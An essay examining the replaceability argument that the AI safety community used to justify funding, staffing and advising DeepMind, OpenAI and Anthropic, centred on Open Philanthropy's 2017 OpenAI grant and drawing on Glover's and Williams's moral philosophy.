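# Would AGI labs have raced anyway? The replaceability argument for partnering with them

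## The argument and the partnerships it was used to defend

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do almost any intellectual work that people do. An AGI lab is a company or nonprofit that openly aims to build one. Three of these labs have had long and close dealings with people who fear the technology: DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014; OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in San Francisco in 2015 that later added a for-profit arm; and Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

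The safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and organisations who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, or write on rationalist forums such as LessWrong. Since about 2010, members have put money into the labs, sat on a lab's board, worked for the labs, advised them and recommended them to others as places to work. Here, "engagement" means any of these activities.

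Someone who thinks a technology may kill everyone would not normally help to pay for it. The usual defence, the replaceability argument, is that somebody else would have supplied the money, staff and introductions, so working with the labs added little to the danger and gained some influence over how they behave. The argument depends on what would have happened had a given person or funder not acted. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so most of the dispute is about how to estimate it.

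### Why a race worries the safety community

A lab that must beat its rivals has a reason to cut short its tests and release early. If all the labs hurry, governments and safety researchers also have less time to prepare. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews theoretical models of this incentive. Its early reference point is a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster would hit both. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

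*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some behavioural evidence. Participants in a simplified race could choose Safe or Unsafe development, where Unsafe was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment can't show how large the effect would be inside a company, but it suggests that the pressure to choose Unsafe comes from the rival as well as from the player's own willingness to take risks.

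A race is competition in which each lab moves faster, or takes less care, because of what its rivals do. Two labs that would each move at full speed even without a rival are not racing in this sense, and removing one would do little to slow the other.

People disagree about which of these describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against the view that AI development resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It replies in part that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined Anthropic, rejects the dilemma for nearly the opposite reason. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025,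 he said that too many of the players have no wish to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He thinks Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out. If he is right, the other labs would have gone fast more or less regardless, but if labs do respond to one another, each new competitor that the safety community helped is part of the reason the rest are hurrying.

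### The main dealings

- December 2010: Founders Fund, the investment firm of Peter Thiel, put $2.3 million into DeepMind for nearly half of the company, according to Blockworks. The fund still held more than 25% when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $600 million, as Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* worked out from company filings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent donor to AI safety work, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1%.
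- December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors, Thiel among them. It expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and took a seat on its board.
- May 2021: Anthropic (2021) announced a first large funding round of $124 million. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google.
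- 2022: Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to effective altruist causes, led the round, and Tallinn took part again.

Money is the easiest part of engagement to count but may not be the most important. In July 2023, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) presented these investments to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and also listed indirect help. That help included job recommendations from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism; a 2015 Future of Life Institute conference, which Musk attended before he co-founded OpenAI; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Singularity Summit, which gave DeepMind's founders their chance to pitch to Thiel.

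The same few people also appear repeatedly. Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017. By 2021 he was running Anthropic with his sister Daniela, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine others had left OpenAI to join them.

### The 2017 grant

The grant to OpenAI has drawn the most argument of all these dealings, partly because the funder explained it publicly. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in unrestricted general support. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, and he and one other board member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

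The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had committed, but about four fifths of what Musk gave early on, which was $38 million according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations in industry that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It expected such organisations to be essential for making technical safety research possible, giving concerns about AI risk some credibility, and shaping policy once powerful AI looked near. It also expected to learn about the field and meet leading researchers through the partnership.

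Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He wanted to push for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that studied the risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making this grant far larger than its others in the area. It thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It considered plans for more than ten years ahead unreliable, so a close relationship that could adapt seemed more valuable than any single line of research. Open Philanthropy also dislikes supplying too much of a grantee's budget, but OpenAI had substantial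 funding from other sources.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out to be a mistake if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some to appear.

For follow-up the funder set itself three questions:

1. Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
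2. Was OpenAI still one of the few leading groups, in talent and in its likelihood of progress towards transformative AI?
3. How closely did its leaders and Open Philanthropy agree on the main questions of risk?

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

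In an unusual set of disclosures, Open Philanthropy said that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits for its criteria largely on the views of its technical advisers. At least two of those advisers worked for the grantee, so the judgement was not an outside opinion. That does not make it wrong, and few people in 2017 would have left OpenAI off such a list.

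Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant on influence. Its write-up does not discuss acceleration, meaning how much sooner an action brings about powerful AI. Open Philanthropy did not estimate whether its $30 million or its name would speed up OpenAI, and did not list this among its follow-up questions. Nor did it argue that OpenAI would have done just as well without the grant. Its remark about other sources of money comes closest, but it made that remark to explain why it was comfortable with its share of the budget. The claim that the grant changed little about OpenAI's progress came later, when people began to ask what harm had come with the influence.

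### The argument in steps

Put together from the 2017 rationale and the later defences, the argument runs:

1. The labs would exist without the safety community's help.
2. They would compete with one another anyway.
3. So engagement adds little harm.
4. Engagement gives access: a board seat, information, a hearing.
5. Access reduces risk.

If all of this holds, engagement makes the world safer, provided that the reduction in risk outweighs whatever "little" harm remains. The 2017 write-up supplies the steps about access, but the steps about the counterfactual have to come from elsewhere. The argument depends heavily on how strong a claim the first counterfactual step is.

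The replaceability argument may claim only that a lab would have existed without its partners. It may also claim that the lab would have grown as large, with the same staff and computing power, or that it would have moved as fast. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A research group with a famous director can survive for years on a tenth of the budget. A lab that fails to get a grant might spend nine months raising the money elsewhere, then reach the same size but make its discoveries nine months later. For anyone who thinks that time to prepare is scarce, the harm of giving the grant is the loss of those nine months. The conclusion that engagement adds little harm therefore requires evidence that the lab would have moved as fast, not just that it would have existed.

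OpenAI was already fifteen months old at the time of the 2017 grant, so there is little reason to doubt that it would have existed without the money. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz put the probability of OpenAI not starting up at "effectively 0%", and he is surely right. He also made the more important claim that the grant probably did not add to acceleration, because OpenAI had other ways to fill the funding gap. Whether Anthropic would have existed without the safety community is a fair question, because its lead investor in 2021 and its chief executive both had close ties to that community.

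Defenders also move between claims about one lab and claims about the whole field. Karnofsky's 2025 estimate is about the field. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome the delay in itself, but he thinks the withdrawal would do harm on balance because plenty of other companies would take the capital and much of the talent. That is plausible for 2025 but less so for 2017, when Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations that fitted its description, with a possible third in Vicarious, a smaller AI company. With so few labs, it is less obvious who would have stepped in.

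### Who defends it and who attacks it

Moskovitz is the plainest defender: OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and he hopes that taking part even slowed things down.

Karnofsky defends the replaceability argument with reservations. In a 2023 interview that a commenter quoted under Remmelt's post, he accepted that faster progress "gives us less time to prepare", but guessed that without OpenAI a similar company would exist and care less about the risks.

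Ben Hoffman, a blogger on the edge of the same community, criticized the grant within weeks. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting an endorsement more than money. In the comments, he objected to enlarging a lab that he thought increased the danger.

Nick Laing, a later forum critic, complained in a comment on Remmelt's post that neither the 2017 write-up nor its defenders addressed the possibility that the grant had sped up a dangerous race.

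Both defenders have a conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round, and Karnofsky works there and is married to its president, which, as 80,000 Hours notes, gives him a large financial stake in the company. Their arguments should be judged on their merits, not their authority. So should Hoffman's, since he had no inside knowledge of the deal and relied on what Open Philanthropy had published.

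Some people could defend the grant and still reject the replaceability argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Remmelt that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence it bought. He also said that the money had hardly mattered to OpenAI's speed, but that the people from effective altruism who went to work there had mattered a great deal.

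## How replacement reduces, delays or fails to cancel a contribution

Greenblatt could judge the grant and the recruits so differently because replacement is a matter of degree. Someone else may supply nearly all of one contribution but only half of another. Even a full replacement can arrive late, and rivals can react to something about the original contribution that the replacement would have lacked.

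### A formula for the net effect

A little algebra keeps these possibilities apart. The notation is a convenience, not a standard one, and the numbers are invented.

net acceleration = (1 − r) × a + k

Here a is the acceleration, in months, that a contribution would cause if nobody replaced it. The replacement fraction r is the share that others would have supplied if the contributor had held back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last term, k, is the extra acceleration, in months, that rivals add in response.

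Suppose a grant would bring powerful AI forward by 10 months if nobody else would have paid, but others would have supplied nine tenths of it (r = 0.9). If rivals do not react, the net acceleration is (1 − 0.9) × 10, or 1 month. If rivals speed up in response and this adds 2 months, the total is 3 months. Most of the harm then comes from the rivals' reaction, which does not depend on r, so 2 months would remain even if r were 1.

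A defender of the grant can fairly object to that figure of 2 months. Had others supplied nine tenths of the money, rivals would have seen nine tenths of the progress and reacted to that too, so k should include only the reaction that the substitute would not have provoked. If rivals respond only to how fast the lab moves, a reaction that adds 2 months when the grant is unreplaced adds only 0.2, and the total is 1.2 months. k can stay large alongside a high r only if rivals react to something the substitute would have lacked, such as a respected name among the backers, or an additional lab when the substitute money would have gone to an existing one.

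It is also easy to overestimate *a*. A lab two years behind the leader can gain six months without bringing powerful AI any closer, unless it later overtakes the leader or publishes something the leader can use. Either term can be negative. Moskovitz's hope that taking part slowed things down requires that the partner slowed the lab itself or that the lab's rivals relaxed.

### Late replacements and small chances

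The value of r depends on what one counts. A second funder who would have given the same sum some months later fully replaces the grant in dollars but not in progress, because the grant still gives the lab a head start. That head start disappears if the lab then has to wait for computer chips that it would have waited for anyway. It may last or even grow if each result lets the lab start on the next.

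Other contributions have only a chance of making a difference. Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) distinguished two ways in which a single act can seem too small to matter. An election has what he called an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't decide the result has no effect on who wins. In a power shortage, by contrast, one person's heater might lengthen the cut for everybody by a hundredth of a second, a real loss but too small for anyone to notice. Glover called the point at which people can notice a difference a discrimination threshold.

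Some things a lab needs, such as surviving its first year or hiring the researcher everyone wants, either happen or don't, like winning the election. Suppose a grant has a 5% chance of deciding whether a lab ever reaches the front rank, and that the lab's arrival there would bring powerful AI forward by 20 months. The expected acceleration is 1 month, the same as from the grant that others would have replaced by nine tenths. In nineteen cases out of twenty, a historian would find that the grant had made no difference. That would not show that the decision had no expected harm, because the funder did not know at the time which case it was in. Glover made a similar point about voting. Someone who already knows the result has no reason to vote for the sake of who wins, and the reason grows as the result becomes less certain.

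The power shortage is a better model for the many small contributions, such as one job among hundreds or one post that recommends a lab to graduates. Glover used a fable to show why these count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage rather than none of it, and he called this the principle of divisibility.

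His principle counters the excuse that one's part is tiny, but not the excuse that someone else would have played it. If a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to fill any gap, the villagers go hungry whichever bandit stays at home.

### Choosing the baseline

Any counterfactual claim compares the real world with an alternative, and people who argue about the labs often have different alternatives in mind. To estimate how much OpenAI has sped up AI, for example, one could compare the real world with one in which the lab and everyone who works there vanish. One could instead suppose that the lab closes and its staff join Google or start their own companies, or that a larger firm absorbs the whole lab. Or one could suppose that the lab continues with slightly less money.

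The answers can differ greatly. If hundreds of skilled people disappear, *a* is large. If the same people disperse to other employers, *a* is smaller, and it could be negative if those employers give them more computing power. If the lab merely has a slightly smaller budget, it might lose a few weeks or nothing. Someone who uses the first comparison to condemn a grant greatly exaggerates the grant's effect, because no grant-maker could have made OpenAI's researchers vanish.

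The sensible baseline is the world that a different decision could have brought about. For Open Philanthropy in 2017, that was an OpenAI with the same staff but without the $30 million and without Karnofsky on its board. For the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, it was a world in which they stayed or took other jobs. A researcher with an offer from a lab should consider both how the lab would do with its next-best candidate and what that candidate would do if the lab didn't hire them.

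On the simple view of replacement, a worker's effect is the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), that this view stops too soon. Whoever takes a job frees another applicant, who takes a second job and frees a third, so the full effect is the sum along the chain. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that the chain may end at a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

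Complete replacement inside one AI lab can still leave the whole field faster. Suppose a physicist who worries about AI takes an engineering job that an equally good engineer would have filled. At that lab, r is 1. But if the other engineer goes to a rival lab, the field has one more engineer than it otherwise would. Similarly, an investor crowded out of one funding round by a donor may put the money into a competitor. If instead the engineer goes to a bank and the investor buys property, replacement does cancel the contribution, as the defenders say. So r should measure replacement across the whole field, not only at the lab.

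The number of people who refuse also matters. Suppose ten jobs at a lab attract twenty good applicants, all from the safety community. If one withdraws, another takes the job, so each applicant's refusal would change very little. If all twenty withdraw, the lab has to hire people it ranked lower or leave jobs unfilled. The replacement fraction is lower for the group than for any one member because each member's most likely substitute is another member.

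Glover saw little use in the common response to this sort of problem, which is to ask "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a full description of the act must include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. With that fact included, asking what would happen if everyone in that position accepted gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. If such facts are left out, the test can lead to disaster. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm because all states should, only to find that no other state had done so.

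Glover seems right about the single applicant. But a large funder or a careers organisation should use the replacement fraction for the group, since its decisions and advice can move many people at once.

### The chemist and the zealous rival

None of this settles who is responsible when somebody else really would have acted. Philosophers return to a case from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book by J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams in which Williams attacked the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall results.

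George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a contemporary without scruples who is likely to push the research with greater zeal. He wants George partly because this other man alarms him.

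If the rival would have brought the weapons forward by 12 months and George would bring them forward by 10, George delays them by 2 months by taking the post, so he does some good. The formula can't represent this case, because r can't exceed 1 and the substitute would do more than the original. Karnofsky's guess that a company in OpenAI's place would have cared less about the risks has the same form. If the alternative is worse, taking part does good even without counting the benefits of access.

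Williams granted all these facts and still thought George would be wrong to accept. He rejected a strong doctrine of negative responsibility, on which a person is responsible for any worse outcome he could have prevented but did not, even when it comes about through someone else's choices. The rival has his own plans, and George's refusal does not make him carry them out. Williams thought that people build their lives around certain commitments. Telling George to drop his commitments whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome treats him as a channel for other people's projects, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

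Williams allowed that replaceability might sometimes justify an act. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, but denied that this was obvious. He suggested it might matter that the people at risk are actual and present.

George's case applies to AI most naturally for staff. A researcher who believes the technology may kill everyone, and who spends each working day making it more capable, is in much the same position as George. The comparison fits a foundation less well. A foundation is committed to reducing the risk and may sincerely think that a partnership helps, and it is not a single person with a life built around a cause. In his later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams set aside, as a separate problem,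 people who act in a public role, whose supporters expect them to get results by means that may be distasteful. A foundation that spends a donor's money probably belongs with them.

Williams also admitted that examples like George's exclude alternatives. George, a chemist with no other offers, has only two options, but Open Philanthropy had several, including a smaller grant for the safety research that OpenAI had first asked about. Even if someone else would have funded OpenAI, it does not follow that the partnership was better than that grant.

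### Side effects and clean hands

Glover also discussed a weapons scientist, and he was more willing to judge the case by its consequences. He thought that if an act makes no difference, its consequences give no reason against it. But he held that people who say "if I don't do it, someone else will" have usually left out most of the consequences.

Even if someone else would take the job, a scientist's refusal can still make a difference. It leaves the scientist free to do other work. The other applicants probably do not choose jobs for their social usefulness, so freeing the conscientious scientist does more good than freeing one of them. Refusing also sets an example. Anyone who takes the job lends the research some respectability, whereas the disappointed applicants would have complained only about the shortage of posts, not about the research. A scientist who declines on principle may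 shift opinion in the profession a little, and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. The job also changes the person who does it. Glover imagined a scientist who accepts and then works as slowly as possible without being sacked, and he doubted that anyone could keep up this pretence for years without it affecting the rest of their life.

He admitted that these effects would not always be enough. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do best to take the job, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a great difference by refusing.

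Most engineers who join a lab are more like the obscure scientist, but Open Philanthropy was closer to Russell. It published its reasoning, the safety community read it closely, and a public refusal would have sent a message that no replacement funder could have cancelled. But Open Philanthropy also hoped to change the lab from inside, which Glover's weapons scientist could hardly expect to do. Glover acknowledged that side effects in favour of accepting have to be counted too.

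Glover also described effects that feed on themselves, which he called spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence falls, so fewer still will buy it. A spiral can also help a small party, when each rise in its vote persuades more people that it could win. He warned that one can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will run. A lab's early backers may start one if the first respected backer attracts others. Rivals' reactions may form another, in which case k is the sum of several rounds of responses.

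Glover and Williams disagreed about integrity. Glover discussed a resolve from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He could admire people who live by this rule, but he did not think it settled what anyone should do, because others may suffer so that one person can keep clean hands. He suspected that someone who refuses to save nineteen lives to preserve their own integrity has become possessive about virtue.

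Williams answered that the charge of self-indulgence fits only people who refuse to do a terrible thing out of concern for their own image as someone who would not do it. A person who cannot bring themselves to do it is thinking about the act itself. He added that a utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, by caring less about other people than about being the sort of person who cares about them.

This is a useful correction, because people who have chosen to work with a lab can easily accuse its critics of wanting to feel morally pure. A critic who opposes funding a lab may simply think the funding does harm. And people can be as attached to seeing themselves as realists as others are to seeing themselves as pure. Neither motive is evidence of how large r is.

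### From careers to funding

The argument reached the safety community mainly through career advice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate named Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able applicant might save nine, so her own contribution would be one life a week. She could instead take a well-paid job and give away most of her salary. Hardly anyone else who might have taken that job would do the same, so she is replaceable as a charity worker but not as a philanthropist.

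MacAskill, then at Oxford and another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extended this to jobs that many people consider harmful. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she causes no more pollution than the person who would otherwise have done the same work, nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

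MacAskill was more careful about jobs where the choice of worker changes who gets hurt. A financial speculator who replaces another will make different trades, and so may harm people whom the other would have spared. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would have, MacAskill held that the good she does must significantly outweigh the harm. He conceded George's case for the sake of argument, but replied that many young people have no such deep commitments and that others have misunderstood their own. An environmentalist's dislike of oil companies, for example, rests on a concern for the climate, and if a job at one would help the climate more, that concern is a reason to take it.

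Much of this applies to a safety-minded engineer who joins a lab, provided that the lab would otherwise have hired someone as good. The comparison with Schindler fits less well, because he ran his factories and so could slow them down. A new engineer who works slowly loses the standing that was supposed to bring influence, so the people who gain the most access are likely to be those who do the most to speed up the lab.

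MacAskill's argument implies that a funder is harder to replace than an employee. A company with a vacancy will normally hire somebody, but a grant adds to a lab's budget, and without it the lab may just have less money. MacAskill called the philanthropist irreplaceable for this reason. An ordinary investor who hopes for a profit may well have substitutes, but fewer people would give away $30 million with no prospect of a return. The replaceability argument for funding a lab therefore needs evidence that other money was available, which the argument about jobs doesn't provide.

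80,000 Hours came to think that people had pushed the argument about jobs too far. In July 2015, five months before OpenAI was announced, it published a correction and apology, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The organisation's early material had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically close to nothing, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The correction pointed out that replacement shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and "we don't know how much less". If the true effect is half the apparent one, a worker in a very harmful job still does a great deal of harm.

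The article gave practical reasons to expect imperfect replacement. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the person who gets the offer is the one it thought best. The article also gave a moral reason. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. This holds under most moral theories that look beyond consequences, and it limits how far any value of r can excuse a direct harm. But the hitman case involves killing a specific person, and it is less clear that the limit applies to funding research that might contribute to a catastrophe years later, with many other people's decisions in between.

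80,000 Hours later returned to the subject in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. One of its test cases was taking a job at a lab that develops dangerous biotechnology in order to blow the whistle if something went badly wrong. MacAskill (2017) concluded there that careers which directly cause significant harm are a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm. By the time of the OpenAI grant, the people who had done most to popularise replaceability no longer treated it as a general justification, so anyone who used it had to show that it held in their particular case.

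### If outsiders cannot change speed, can they change safety?

To argue that partnering with an AGI lab does little harm and much good, a defender has to hold that the lab would have moved about as fast without its partners, but that those partners can change how it behaves. If outsiders cannot affect how fast a lab moves, it is fair to ask why they would be able to affect how safe it is.

Markets may determine a lab's speed, while a few people determine its safety practices. Investors, engineers and chip makers can profit from a faster lab, so when one holds back, another has a reason to step in. Far fewer people profit from a better test for dangerous behaviour, or from a rule about who may stop a release. If the one board member who would have pressed for such a rule stays away, perhaps nobody will press for it. The same partnership can then have an r of 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for safety.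 Sophie's case is similar, because her employer will easily fill her job but nobody else will make her donations.

The reply works best for safety measures that require little from the lab, such as a test that runs alongside training or a small team that studies alignment. It works badly for measures that take time. If competition is so strong that withholding $30 million would not have slowed a lab by a month, it is probably also strong enough to stop a board member from securing six months of extra testing. A defender who believes that no one can control the speed of development cannot also count delayed releases among the expected benefits of a board seat.

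The reply also depends on an existing market, so it is weaker for the young nonprofit of 2017 than for a company with customers and many willing investors.

Critics also have a consistency problem if they claim that the safety community sped the labs up a great deal but never made them safer. They can answer that a lab gladly accepts money and engineers but resists advice that would slow it down. That is plausible, and it relies on the same commercial pressure as the defenders' reply. The two sides disagree about whether the labs already had as much money and talent as they could use. If they did, more of either changed little, but if they were short, the safety community's help went where the labs most wanted to use it.

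A fair accounting should ask what would have happened otherwise for both the good and the harm a lab's partner contributes to, but it can be tempting to count them by different rules. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog criticizing MacAskill's advice about finance observed that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good their gifts do, while responsibility for the industry's harm feels shared and so less personal. A lab's partner can likewise attribute the lab's speed to the market but claim a new safety team as its own achievement. When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, Amodei and Christiano were already working there, so some of the safety work he meant to push for already had advocates inside the lab.

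## Would the labs have existed without the safety community?

The first claim in the replaceability argument, that the labs would have existed anyway, is easy to accept for the 2017 grant but harder for the foundings. Long before members of the safety community had much money to give, they were writing about superhuman machines and introducing people to one another, and some founders of each lab read the writing and met the people. The worry that this backfired dates back to at least 2021, when Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours about the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence. Berger neither endorsed nor dismissed this view.

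### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, under an earlier name, to build a superhuman AI. He soon decided that such a machine would be lethal unless its builders first learned to control its goals, and he has argued this ever since. Peter Thiel became one of the institute's main donors. In 2006 the institute began holding the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines smarter than people, when most AI researchers avoided the subject.

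Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had had ties to this community for years. Around 2000 he worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", which Legg had suggested. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended with a discussion of the dangers. Legg met Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes how Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose fund became DeepMind's first large investor.

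Hassabis and Legg would have wanted to build AGI without Yudkowsky. Hassabis, a chess prodigy and games designer, had studied neuroscience to learn how to build AI, and Legg had been thinking about general intelligence for a decade. In 2010 they needed an investor for a company with no product and a goal that most scientists found embarrassing. Few investors would have backed such a company, and the one they found was at the summit because he already supported the institute that ran it.

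Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind's founders might have had to wait for funding. The wait would probably have been short, because Thiel's first investment was small for venture capital, and by 2013 large companies were competing to buy tiny groups of researchers in the same field. If Hassabis had still been looking for money then, he would very likely have found some, or Google would have offered him a job. So the introduction may have brought DeepMind forward by up to three years. This is a guess based on the dates, and it assumes the founders would have stayed together.

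### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people might be unable to stop a machine much more capable than themselves, so its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goals. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015, and he thanked Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of his posts on machine intelligence. According to a commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of the founders' correspondence, Musk and Altman both met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

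In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, says the purpose was to get the people who hoped to build AGI talking to the people who feared it. The two groups mostly didn't talk, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, attended alongside Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. By the end of the year Musk and Sutskever had both co-founded OpenAI. The conference may have helped bring that about, but Musk was already alarmed, and other people had their own reasons to recruit Sutskever.

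The best evidence of what the founders were thinking is an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers be paid as they would be at a start-up. Musk called the idea "Probably worth a conversation", Tom's Hardware reported.

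Altman used the replaceability argument here as a reason to start a lab, two years before Open Philanthropy's grant. He gave no evidence in the passage that others would succeed without him. He may well have been right, but a founder who acts on this belief also helps make it true for the next founder, who can point to one more lab that will build AGI anyway.

By June the plan was more definite. In a message included in the Tech Emails Files, a searchable collection of the exhibits, Altman proposed to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter about regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggests releasing the letter only once the lab is under way, and Musk replies "Agree on all". Both men took the danger seriously enough to want regulation, but they planned to start the lab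 before publishing the letter.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders testified under oath. Musk said that in 2015 he told Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that he was worried about AI. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his claim that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI.

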